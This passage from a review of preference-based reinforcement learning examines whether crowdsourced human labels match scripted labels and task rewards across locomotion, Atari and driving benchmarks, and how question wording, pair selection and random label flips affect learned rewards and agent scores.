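| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
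| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the performance of crowdsourced labels as "competitive" with both scripted labels and hand-written task rewards. These two claims need separate tests.

#### Compared with scripted labels

The first claim mostly holds. Testing three algorithms with two reward models on locomotion, AntMaze and the simulated hand gives 18 pairs of average scores, each with one score from crowdsourced labels and one from scripted labels. In 17 pairs, the crowdsourced average is either higher than the scripted one or less than 5 points lower.

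The exception is TD3BC with the plain network on locomotion, which scored 23 points lower with crowdsourced labels than with scripted ones. Chance probably doesn't explain the drop on Walker2d's medium dataset, where the score fell from 86.0 ± 1.5 to 26.3 ± 13.5, or on the three datasets of the running robot HalfCheetah. On other datasets, the runs differ too much to tell. For example, the score with crowdsourced labels on Walker2d's medium-expert dataset is 74.5 ± 59.1. Two runs near 109 and one near 6 would produce almost exactly those figures, so a single failed run may explain the whole gap there.

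Replacing the plain network with the transformer reverses the result. With the same algorithm and source of labels, the crowdsourced average rises to 71.8 and the scripted average falls to 63.3. The crowdsourced labels must have contained enough information to train a good agent, but the plain network combined with TD3BC did not extract it.

Even under IQL with the plain network, where the two kinds of label nearly tied overall (73.7 against 73.3), crowdsourced labels scored lower on seven of the nine datasets. A 17-point advantage on hopper-medium-replay made up for most of those losses. Some of the losses were small but consistent, as on HalfCheetah's medium dataset, where scripted labels gave 47.0 ± 0.1 and crowdsourced labels 43.3 ± 0.2.

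#### Compared with the task reward

On the locomotion tasks, agents trained on crowdsourced labels scored 8 to 13 points below the oracle agent with IQL, and 23 to 28 points below it with CQL. Agents trained on scripted labels fell short by almost the same amount, so most of the loss comes from learning a reward from comparisons rather than from having people make them.

On the simulated hand, CQL with the plain network averaged 40.2 when trained on crowdsourced labels and 2.1 when trained on the task reward. With scripted labels it averaged 42.4, so human judgment can't explain the advantage over the task reward. The runs on the task reward seem to have failed. For example, on the recordings of an expert opening a door, the agent trained on the task reward scored below zero, while those trained on either kind of label scored above 100.

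#### The games

Yuan and colleagues write that crowdsourced labels "consistently outperformed" scripted ones on Atari. Agents trained on crowdsourced labels have the higher average score in all five games, a result that would occur about once in 32 times if each game were a coin toss. But in Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the advantage is at most 2.1 points and smaller than the spread between runs. The advantage in Qbert is large, but the three scripted runs differ so much that it could be due to chance.

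Breakout is the only game with a clear difference. The agent trained on human labels scored 33.5, and the agent trained on scripted labels scored 3.0. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a sum of rewards leaves out. One such detail could be whether the paddle is moving toward the ball, which a person can see even in a clip that earns no points. Christiano and colleagues point out that in games with rare rewards, a script fairly often has to compare two clips that both earn nothing, and can't rank them. No one has tested whether this explains the scripted agent's lower score in Breakout.

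#### Driving

The driving results favour human labels more convincingly. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination. The recordings for each task contain 800 drives by a moderately good agent and 200 by an expert.

| Driving task | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowdsourced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a three-lane road | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.03 |
| Left turn at an intersection | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |
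| Reacting to cars that cut in | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |

The left turn accounts for three quarters of the total advantage over scripted labels. Yuan and colleagues show one turn in which the agent trained on crowdsourced labels waits behind another car, while the agent trained on the task reward drives into it. The task reward subtracts 40 for a collision, but it also adds reward for distance and subtracts 0.3 for every time step. As with the car speeding toward a wall, a script will tend to rate the car that keeps moving higher if the clip ends just before the crash. This would explain why the scripted labels did poorly, but not why the task reward did, because an agent that learns from the reward over whole drives does encounter the collision penalty.

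Yuan and colleagues also describe the agent trained on human labels as more conservative. But its average speed was lower than the oracle agent's only when cruising (12.6 compared with 13.7), and it drove slightly faster in the left turn and cut-in tasks.

### Copied figures and three runs

The table above omits the task-reward averages for TD3BC because four of the nine scores being averaged in Yuan and colleagues' results are probably copying errors. On all three Walker2d datasets, the task-reward scores for TD3BC and IQL have the same means and standard deviations: 80.91 ± 3.17, 82.15 ± 3.03 and 111.72 ± 0.86. The TD3BC task-reward score on hopper-medium-replay, 64.42 ± 21.52, is also the score of an IQL agent trained on scripted labels. Two different algorithms are very unlikely to produce the same figures to two decimal places.

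At least one crowdsourced score is also repeated elsewhere. CQL with the plain network scores 46.95 ± 11.91 in the medium-sized maze with varied goals, and the same figures appear for an IQL agent in a separate experiment with only 100 labels. This score is part of the AntMaze average that gives crowdsourced labels their largest advantage under CQL, 37.1 compared with 29.3, so that advantage is uncertain. Kim and colleagues also list the same scripted score, 66.13 ± 3.36, for two reward models on the same maze, which is suspicious. None of these repeats affects the comparison between 74.8 and 51.9 on the locomotion tasks.

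The small number of runs is a more general problem. With three runs per condition, a difference has to be roughly three to four times its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On hopper-medium-replay, IQL with the plain network scored 70.1 ± 14.3 with scripted labels and 87.1 ± 6.1 with crowdsourced ones. The standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{14.3^2 + 6.1^2}{3}} \approx 9.0$$

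so the 17-point advantage is only 1.9 standard errors.

More runs on the same label set would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from randomness in training. To find out how much the score would change if other people labelled the clips, or if the same people labelled other clips, researchers would have to collect several independent sets of human labels for the same task.

### Ten labels instead of thousands

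The most recent comparison, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), uses far fewer labels, starting with only ten labelled pairs of clips. A network that other researchers had already trained on large video collections measures how similar the clips in those pairs are to unlabelled clips. If an unlabelled pair resembles a labelled one, the method gives it the same label. It spreads the ten labels over about 10,000 pairs from the D4RL recordings, dropping pairs for which the evidence is weak. The reward model then learns from both the original and the inferred labels.

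The main experiments use scripted labels. When Luu and colleagues used human labels instead, the average score fell from 78.6 to 75.5. The score fell much more, from 108.1 to 90.8, on walker2d-medium-expert, a dataset that mixes recordings of an expert walker and a partly trained one. Averaged over six datasets, that 17.3-point loss alone would lower the mean by 2.9 points, almost the entire 3.1-point difference.

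The human labels for this dataset don't seem to be bad. Luu and colleagues took their D4RL preference data from Kim and colleagues, whose agents scored between 108 and 110 on walker2d-medium-expert with 100 human labels, whichever reward model they used. If the labels in the 2026 comparison come from the same set, the loss is more likely due to the small number of labels than to their quality. With ten labels, each is a tenth of the evidence, and the method copies an unusual judgment to many similar pairs.

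### The scores favour the scripted labels

Most of these comparisons score the trained agents by the task reward. This favours agents trained on scripted labels, because those labels are derived from the same reward, and the effect can be large.

An agent trained on human labels can score lower even when the annotators make no mistakes. Suppose a walking robot's reward for each step it stays up is its speed plus 1. An agent trained on scripted labels hops on one leg at speed 5. An agent trained on human labels walks normally at speed 4, because the annotators followed instructions to mark down one-legged hopping. Over 1,000 steps, the hopping agent earns 6,000 and the walking agent 5,000. If an expert earns 6,000 and a random agent about 0, the hopping agent's normalized score is 100 and the walking agent's is 83. This 17-point difference could be mistaken for the effect of poor labels.

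Kim and colleagues justify the measure by noting that experts in robotics and reinforcement learning supplied their labels. But these experts often disagreed with the scripted labels, which suggests that they didn't always judge clips by the task reward. This weakens the argument, and it is weaker still for a crowd without such training.

Despite the bias, human labels led to more task reward than scripted labels on Ant and Enduro, because the annotators rewarded intermediate steps that made the task easier to learn. The bias is also smaller when the measure is an outcome that everyone agrees on, such as whether a driving agent reaches its destination. The success rate doesn't depend on how the reward weighs lane changes against lost time. This may help explain why crowdsourced labels did particularly well on this measure, although three driving tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

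An alternative is to let people judge the finished agents. Kim and colleagues did this for AntMaze, without telling the evaluators which agent each clip showed. The evaluators preferred agents trained with the Preference Transformer to those trained with the simpler reward models. Yuan and colleagues asked five people which of three walking robots moved most like a human. Neither experiment compared an agent trained on human labels with one trained on scripted labels.

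### Datasets where the reward hardly matters

The recordings also limit the comparison, because an offline agent can score well on some datasets even when its reward is wrong, as the pen tasks showed. We can't detect bad labels by comparing agents on such a dataset.

If the reward model has learned nothing and gives every step a reward of zero, no action looks better than any other, and IQL imitates all the recorded actions equally. This alone can produce a good agent if many of the recordings come from an expert, so Yuan and colleagues left out the expert recordings of Atari games.

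Suppose the useless reward model gives every step the same positive reward c. An episode of T steps then earns cT, so the agent does best by making the episode last as long as possible. If an episode ends when the robot falls, the agent learns to stay on its feet, which is a large part of what earns the task reward. Christiano and colleagues recognised that an agent can learn about the task from such endings even when it never sees the reward. They removed these endings from their robot tasks and replaced them with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the labels.

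The published scores suggest that some datasets are insensitive to the choice of reward. On walker2d-medium-expert, Kim and colleagues trained IQL agents on the task reward and on six combinations of label source and reward model, and all seven scores lie between 107.8 and 110.4. Yuan and colleagues' five IQL scores on the same dataset lie between 109.1 and 111.7, and their scores for opening a door from expert recordings lie between 105.0 and 106.7. Either every reward was good enough, or the reward made little difference. A run with a constant reward would show which, but the comparisons on these datasets don't include one.

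Very low scores are just as uninformative. With TD3BC, no source of reward raised the score above 3.4 on any of the four larger AntMaze datasets. Only the two small mazes can show a real difference between the labels, so Yuan and colleagues' average over all six AntMaze datasets may make human and scripted labels look more alike than they are.

This leaves a few datasets to decide most of the comparisons. The clearest example is hopper-medium-replay, where Yuan and colleagues' IQL scores range from 22.7 to 97.4 depending on the source of reward. But on this dataset the two groups with complete comparisons reached opposite results:

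| hopper-medium-replay, IQL | Plain network, scripted → human | Transformer, scripted → human |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 500 labels from researchers | 62.8 → 11.6 | 94.2 → 84.5 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2,000 labels from a crowd | 70.1 → 87.1 | 64.4 → 22.7 |

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, human labels severely hurt the agent's performance with the plain network but did little harm with the transformer. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, human labels helped with the plain network but severely hurt performance with the transformer. Both experiments used the same recordings and offline algorithm, but they differed in their annotators, number of labels, clip length and reward model training settings.

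## How does the experimental setup change the labels and the results?

The two conflicting experiments on hopper-medium-replay differed in several ways, so their results can't show which difference mattered. Finding out requires changing only one part of the setup while keeping the task the same. Some parts affect the annotator directly, such as the question, instructions, clips, permitted answers and practice beforehand. Others affect which labels are collected and how they are used, such as the choice of pairs to send out and the reward model to fit.

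Researchers have run controlled tests of question wording, answer format, pair selection and the choice of reward model. Yuan and colleagues kept clip length, playback speed, tie rules and practice the same within each type of task, so their benchmark can't measure the effects of these factors, though it gives reasons to suspect that they matter.

### Instructions, clips and practice

Yuan and colleagues asked their annotators which of two videos was more helpful for achieving the agent's goal. Each task then had its own criteria. For driving on a three-lane road, the annotators applied these rules in order:

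1. Prefer a car that reaches the endpoint to one that doesn't, and a car that stays on the road without colliding to one that doesn't.
2. If the average speeds differ by more than 3 metres per second, prefer the faster car.
3. Prefer a car that stays in the target lane throughout.
4. If the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second and the cars spend about the same time in the target lane, "equal" is allowed.

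The left-turn task has no lane rule and no 3-metre threshold, so the faster car wins as long as neither car crashes. On the three-lane road, if two cars both drive safely in the right lane and one is 1 metre per second faster, no rule picks a winner, and the difference is too large for a tie. Two careful annotators could therefore label this pair differently without breaking any instruction.

The clips also make the thresholds hard to apply. A driving clip lasts five seconds (50 steps of 0.1 seconds). Trained agents average about 13 metres per second on this road, so they cover about 65 metres per clip. A speed difference of 0.2 metres per second changes that distance by one metre, which few people could judge by eye.

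| Tasks | Steps per clip | Frames per second | Playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion and AntMaze | 200 | 50 | 4.0 s |
| Simulated hand | 50 | 15 | 3.3 s |
| Driving | 50 | 15 | 3.3 s |
| Atari | 40 | 20 | 2.0 s |

The driving clips play at 15 frames per second, which is one and a half times real speed. This could make a car look faster or a near miss look more dangerous, but both clips in a pair play at the same rate, so the effect on the comparison may be small.

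The instructions also differ in how far they ask annotators to look ahead. In AntMaze, annotators should prefer a robot that walks normally to one that is heading the wrong way, much as the regret model would predict. When the simulated hand hammers a nail, they should prefer a clip in which the nail is already fully in the wood to one in which the hand is still driving it in. That rule favors the state on the screen, even if the second clip shows equally good hammering. The same reward formula has to fit both kinds of label.

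For Breakout, Enduro and Qbert, annotators had to prefer the clip with the higher score, as the script does. If neither two-second clip earns a point, this instruction doesn't help, and annotators have to rely on their sense of the game. Yuan and colleagues asked them to watch a video of each Atari game and play it for at least ten minutes. Practice may therefore have contributed to the large advantage of human labels in Breakout, but there was no group of annotators who hadn't played for comparison. The researchers also gave annotators five worked examples per task, which raised accuracy in a separate driving test.

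### Changing the question but not the task

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether the way researchers ask for labels changes the rule people use to choose. They used the delivery van task from the 2022 study of regret. They again taught every participant the rewards beforehand, so any difference between groups should come from how people used the rewards, not from different ideas about what was valuable.

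In this task, each move on an ordinary road subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 point and stays in place, and the destination adds 50. Suppose one van drives back and forth between two coins for three moves and scores 0, while another drives three moves toward the destination and scores -3. The first van has the higher partial return, which is the sum of rewards within the clip, but the second has lower regret because it has made better progress toward the 50 points.

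The researchers tried three ways of influencing the choice:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling participants to use the number.
- They taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice pairs with feedback.
- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

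They then measured how well the intended model predicted each group's labels compared with the labels of a control group.

| Change to the setup | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed | 39 to 43 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same task | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no |
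| New question only | 9 | small (p < 0.05) | not significant |
| New question only, with chance outcomes | 10 | not tested | not significant |

Displaying the quantity is only a proof of concept, since it requires the reward that researchers normally want to learn. Training and wording are practical. But when participants had to learn a second task with different rewards, those trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and rated their ability to apply the rule lower (4.6 compared with 6.0 on a seven-point scale). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue prevented the training from working.

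There was also less room for improvement, because people tend to judge by regret anyway. On the new task, the regret model fitted the untrained group's labels better than the partial return model fitted the labels of people trained to use partial return. Annotators can evidently apply a rule they only partly agree with. In the original task, people trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret.

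#### An unintended shift

The last row of the table comes from a version of the task with tunnels that send the van to a random place. This separates a good decision from a lucky outcome, which the 2022 study couldn't do. The researchers wanted one group to judge by outcomes, counting both the points collected and the van's prospects at the end, so they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The labels moved only slightly toward the intended rule but significantly toward regret, which ignores luck. The team had chosen its earlier questions by voting on a list of candidates, yet the regret question had no significant effect. Researchers therefore can't assume that a question will have the effect they intended.

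#### How strong the evidence is

The wording experiment is the easiest to interpret, because the groups differed only in the wording they saw. In the training experiment, the trained groups also saw a different question from the control group, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the wording may explain part of the effect.

Both experiments also lost many participants because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues screened people much as the 2022 study had. Screening removed 33 of 60 people from the wording experiment and 19 of 49 from the training experiment. In the training experiment, it removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The statistical tests compare individual labels, although each person supplied up to 50 of them. With nine or ten people per group,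 one or two unusual participants could affect the results more than the p-values reflect.

#### Labels that fit the model but teach it less

The researchers also trained reward models on the labels and checked how often the resulting policies were nearly optimal. Judging by the plotted results, the changed questions led to better rewards for both models in the task without tunnels, but the paper reports no significance test for this.

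Training labelers on partial return made their labels fit the standard reward model more closely, but the rewards learned from those labels were worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse rewards to a known weakness of partial return: labels comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every move's reward. Pairs of unequal length can, but only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a clip that ended early.

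The control group labelled the same pairs, so the pairs alone can't explain the difference. Untrained participants probably gave some credit for progress toward the destination, which may have helped the reward model identify it. A setup that makes human labels more like scripted ones can therefore remove useful information.

### Rating one answer or choosing between two

The answer format can change labels too. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 conversations, each with two possible replies from a language model. They had 33 people from a graduate computer science course label the conversations in two formats. In one, annotators rated each reply separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both replies and chose the better one or neither. The same two people labelled each conversation in both formats, at different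 times and in a different order.

Annotators agreed with each other at similar rates in both formats. Two people made the same choice 59% of the time when they compared replies directly, and 54% of the time when the researchers derived the choice from separate ratings. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for derived ones. These results don't support the common belief that comparisons produce more reliable data than ratings.

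The individual labels changed much more. When the researchers compared each person's choices across the two formats, only 60% matched. In another 28%, the person had a preference in only one format, and in the remaining 12% the preference reversed. Each person used each format only once, so some of these changes may be inconsistency that would also appear if they answered the same question twice.

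Annotators also disagreed about different conversations in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a conversation ambiguous if its two annotators' ratings were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous conversations in the two formats was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while unrelated sets of that size would overlap by roughly 0.1. A conversation that divides annotators in one format is therefore often uncontroversial in the other, which is a problem for removing "difficult" items based on a single round of labelling.

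The format may affect answers less in robot or driving tasks than these results suggest. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations, whereas the driving annotators had ranked rules. More specific instructions leave less room for the format to influence the answer.

### Which pairs go to the annotators

Most recordings contain far more possible pairs than anyone could label. The simplest approach is to pick pairs at random. Active selection instead uses the current reward model to find the pairs whose labels should improve it the most.

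Yuan and colleagues compared random selection with two active methods, collecting 100 new crowdsourced labels for each. Both active methods trained several reward models on 20 random pairs, chose 40 more pairs, retrained the models, and chose the last 40. The disagreement method picked the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most, while the entropy method picked those with the most uncertain prediction. All agents used IQL with the plain network.

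| Dataset | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 42.8 ± 5.3 | 63.3 ± 8.6 | 44.5 ± 6.8 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 46.95 ± 11.91 | 64.43 ± 6.57 | 62.69 ± 7.51 |

The AntMaze row is unreliable. Its random score is the same as the paper's score for CQL, and its entropy score, 62.69 ± 7.51, is the same as the score for IQL with all 2,000 labels. At least some of these figures are probably copying errors, so only the Hopper row can support a conclusion.

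On Hopper, disagreement raised the score by 20.5 points, about 3.5 times the standard error across three runs, so randomness in training probably doesn't explain the gain. However, each method had only one set of labels, so the gain might not recur with other annotators or another random draw of 100 pairs.

#### Why disagreement and entropy can choose different pairs

An example shows how the two methods differ. Three reward models predict the probability that an annotator will prefer the first clip in each of two pairs. For one pair they predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and for the other they all predict 0.5. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, so the average prediction is equally uncertain. But the models' predictions differ only for the first pair, where a label would show which of them is wrong. The clips in the second pair may be equally good, in which case the label will be a tie or nearly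 random.

Information gain, another selection method, makes this distinction explicit. It takes the uncertainty of the average prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual models:

$$\text{gain} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here pₘ is the prediction of model m, p̄ is the average prediction over all M models, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The first pair has a gain of 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits, and the second has a gain of 1 − 1 = 0. The subtraction keeps the method from requesting labels for pairs where every model gives each option a 50% chance.

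#### Active selection with scripted and crowdsourced labels

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested information gain on 12 offline datasets. Each reward model started with eight labels and received 60 more, either for random pairs or for pairs with high information gain. A script generated the labels and got roughly 5 to 15% of them wrong. The researchers compared five ways of estimating the model's uncertainty, including their own PreferenceEKF, which updates a probability distribution over reward models after every label.

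The benefit of active selection depended on the method. Each method was scored by how well it predicted held-out labels over the course of training. Active selection raised this score by 0.12 for an ensemble of five networks, a clear improvement, and by 0.03 and 0.04 for two other methods. The gain for PreferenceEKF was 0.01, which could be chance, and for the fifth method active selection was no better than random selection.

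The choice of method mattered more than the choice of pairs. With active selection, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Active selection raised PreferenceEKF's score by only 0.01, so with random pairs PreferenceEKF would still beat the ensemble by about 0.04. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random selection for all five methods. Disagreement, which helped in the Hopper experiment, was less reliable here.

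Better predictions didn't lead to clearly better agents. Averaged over all the tasks, agents trained on the actively learned reward models performed similarly whichever method produced the rewards, and they did as well as agents trained on the task reward or slightly worse. The datasets come from the same collection in which some recordings produce good agents under almost any reward, so this test may not be sensitive enough to detect an improvement.

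None of the methods predicted the crowdsourced labels very well. Zhou and Biyik blame this on mixing annotators with different preferences, since their method assumes a single annotator. Annotators also make errors and tend to judge by something other than a sum of rewards, which would make their labels harder to predict too. The gains with scripted labels therefore don't show that active selection works with a crowd. The best evidence for that is still the single Hopper comparison.

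### Six scores from one set of labels

Once the labels exist, researchers still have to choose a reward model and an offline algorithm. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on the same 2,000 crowdsourced labels for hopper-medium-replay with every combination of two reward models and three algorithms:

| Algorithm | Plain network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 87.1 ± 6.1 | 22.7 ± 0.8 |
| CQL | 1.8 ± 0.0 | 53.0 ± 13.0 |
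| TD3BC | 25.8 ± 12.3 | 41.4 ± 20.9 |

The scores range from 1.8 to 87.1, even though the recordings and labels stay the same. Replacing the plain network with the transformer lowers the score by 64 points with IQL but raises it by 51 points with CQL. A researcher who tried only CQL with the plain network might have concluded that the labels were worthless.

The reversal also means that neither reward model simply captures human judgment better. If the transformer had learned the labels poorly, it should have harmed the CQL agent as well. The result depends on how the learned reward interacts with the algorithm, perhaps because of the reward's scale or its errors on behaviour that the labelled clips didn't cover. Nobody has tested these explanations on this dataset.

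The two versions also differ in more than the type of network. The plain version combines three networks and limits each reward to between −1 and 1, while the transformer version uses a single network. The transformer agent failed consistently, as the small spread of 0.8 points in its IQL result shows. If its three runs shared one trained reward model, a single bad fit would be enough to explain this.

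The hopper-medium-replay dataset also affects the overall ranking. With crowdsourced labels and IQL, the plain network leads the transformer by 73.3 to 69.1 across all nine locomotion datasets. Without hopper-medium-replay, the transformer leads by 74.9 to 71.6.

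## How much does label error harm the trained agent?

Researchers can measure the harm directly by flipping a chosen share of the labels at random and training an agent on the result. The clips and the original labels stay the same, so any drop in the agent's score comes from the flips or from chance. In most of these experiments, flipping 10% of the labels does little damage, but flipping 40% usually does a lot. Unlike these random flips, human errors are often spread unevenly across pairs.

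### The arithmetic of random flips

Suppose an annotator prefers clip A to clip B with probability p, and a slip reverses the answer with probability e. The recorded label favours A if the annotator preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did. The probability of a label for A is therefore

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.1, p′ is 0.82. Clip A still wins most comparisons, so the order stays the same, but the signal is weaker. At e = 0.5, p′ is 0.5 whichever clip the annotator prefers, so the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 the order reverses.

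The formula leads to a rule of thumb for how many labels the flips waste. Count a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1. Without flips, the average label is 2p − 1. With flips, it shrinks to (1 − 2e)(2p − 1). If the annotator's preference is weak, the average of n labels has a standard error of about 1/√n either way. The signal is then (1 − 2e)(2p − 1)√n standard errors from zero. A smaller set of clean labels gives an equally strong signal if its size is

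$$n_{\text{clean}} = n\,(1-2e)^2$$

The rule assumes that slips are independent, that they are equally likely on every pair, and that p is close to 0.5. The last assumption makes the rule optimistic. When p is 0.9, clean labels hardly vary, so a few of them determine p quite precisely, and flips reduce that precision more. The last column of this table comes from a calculation with Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine a quantity.

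| Share of labels flipped | Clean labels equivalent to 1,000 flipped ones, p near 0.5 | The same, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 810 | 606 |
| 10% | 640 | 390 |
| 20% | 360 | 168 |
| 40% | 40 | 15 |

Flips also distort the learned reward, and more labels can't fix this. In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 0.9 means that the reward sums of the two clips differ by 2.2, and a preference of 0.99 means they differ by 4.6. With 10% flips, a reward model that doesn't allow for errors learns differences of 1.5 and 2.1 instead. The second difference should be about twice the first, but it is only 1.4 times as large. An agent weighing a rare disaster against many small gains may then make the wrong choice, even though every pair is still in the right order. The 2017 adjustment of the loss, 0.9P + 0.05, is the flip formula with e = 0.05, so it removes this distortion if 5% of labels are wrong.

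Whether label error harms an agent also depends on how many labels its task needs. If 400 clean labels are enough, 1,000 labels with 10% flipped at random will probably be enough too.

### Mistakes and different goals in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared human labels with scripted ones, then measured how much of the gap random mistakes could explain. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from labelled 1.7-second clips collected throughout training. A full experiment used 6,800 labels. The annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning.

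Across nine games, agents trained on human labels outperformed those trained on scripted labels only in Beamrider. Results were similar in most games, but the agents trained on human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Yuan and colleagues later found the opposite in Breakout with offline training. Each scripted result averages three runs, while each human result comes from one.

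Ibarz and colleagues put the annotators' mistake rate at 5% to 10%. They don't explain how they counted mistakes. If they compared the labels with the game score, the figure is the share of labels that contradicted the score, including cases where the annotator had a different goal.

They then trained agents on scripted labels with different shares of mistakes. Error rates similar to the annotators' had only a minor effect in most games, as the rule of thumb would predict. With 10% of labels flipped, 6,800 labels are worth about 4,350 clean ones, so this should hurt performance less than halving the number of labels. The reward model also used the adjusted loss function, which already allows for 5% of labels being wrong.

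The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where label errors did serious harm. Points are rare in this game, so in many pairs neither clip earns any and the script marks a tie. If 95% of the pairs were ties, only 340 of the 6,800 labels would show what earns points, and a 10% error rate would corrupt 34 of them. Points are also rare in Private Eye, but Ibarz and colleagues don't report the same sensitivity there. Errors could do less damage in that game because agents trained with uncorrupted preference labels already performed much worse than agents that only imitated the expert.

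Random mistakes did little harm outside Montezuma's Revenge, so they probably don't explain the poor results from human feedback in Breakout and Pong. A more likely explanation is that the annotators' goals differed from the game score. They prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down clips in which the character died, though the game score doesn't penalize dying, and the agent became passive.

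Annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They probably meant to encourage exploration, but the learned reward trapped the agent in unproductive, repetitive behaviour. These consistent preferences did more damage than random errors at a similar rate.

### Scripts that err in five ways

Annotators also do things that a random flip doesn't imitate, such as declining to answer. The B-Pref benchmark therefore compares five altered scripts, one at a time, with an error-free one. Lee and colleagues trained agents online on four tasks: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot called Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks. They used PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method, and PEBBLE, which first lets the agent explore without reward so that the early clips are varied enough to be worth comparing.

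| Script | How it labels a pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | flips 10% of labels | often poor |
| Random choice | draws the label from the Bradley-Terry formula | often poor |
| Ties | marks a tie if the reward sums are close | efficient, and better than error-free labels on Quadruped |
| Skipping | discards the pair if neither clip reaches a minimum reward | efficient, and better than error-free labels on Quadruped |
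| Short-sightedness | gives more weight to the end of each clip | not discussed separately |

A flipped label pushes the reward model in the wrong direction, while a tie or a skipped pair only withholds a judgment. An error-free script may do worse than one that uses ties because it trains the reward model to separate clips that are practically equal. This suggests that letting human annotators mark a tie or skip a pair is better than forcing them to guess.

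The results don't show whether random choice does more or less harm than a flip rate of 10%, because the error rate of the random-choice script depends on the units of the reward. Doubling all rewards would turn a difference of 1 between two clips' reward sums into a difference of 2, and the script's error rate on that pair would fall from 27% to 12%. The overall error rate probably also changes during training. Early on, most clips earn similar amounts, so many labels are close to random.

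Lee and colleagues also tried to protect the reward model from the 10% flips by softening the labels, so that (1, 0) became (0.95, 0.05), but the gain was marginal. They describe this as following the 2017 method, which actually adjusts the prediction rather than the label. If the predicted sums are 8.0 and 2.0 and the label is flipped, softening the label only lowers the loss from 6.0 to about 5.7, while the 2017 adjustment limits it to about 3.0. The small gain from softened labels therefore doesn't show that the 2017 adjustment is also ineffective.

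Real annotators probably combine several of these habits. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) mixed all five error types for 30 simulated users who rated single clips as good or bad. The errors changed 16% of the labels in one condition and 28% in another. The methods they compared ranked largely the same, so a comparison on clean labels may still identify the better method even if label errors make all of them perform worse.

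### Flip rates from 10% to 40%

In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) tested higher flip rates in offline training. They used the human labels released by Kim et al. and An et al., 100 to 500 per dataset, and flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of those that weren't ties. Each score is the average of eight runs.

They give 5% to 38% as a realistic range of error rates, citing a disagreement rate of about 25% between annotators. But disagreement overstates individual error. If two annotators err independently at rate e, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the pairs, so 25% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 15% each. The error rate is lower still if some of the disagreement comes from annotators using different criteria. A flip rate of 40% is therefore more of a stress test than a description of typical annotators.

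The table shows average normalized scores over six datasets for three methods. SARA, the researchers' own method, rewards behaviour for resembling the preferred clips as a group.

| Method | No flips added | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| DPPO | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 51.7 |
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |

Flipping 10% of the labels barely changed any of the averages. At 20%, the Preference Transformer's average fell by 10 points and DPPO's by 14, while SARA's did not fall. The harm from a given error rate therefore depends on the method.

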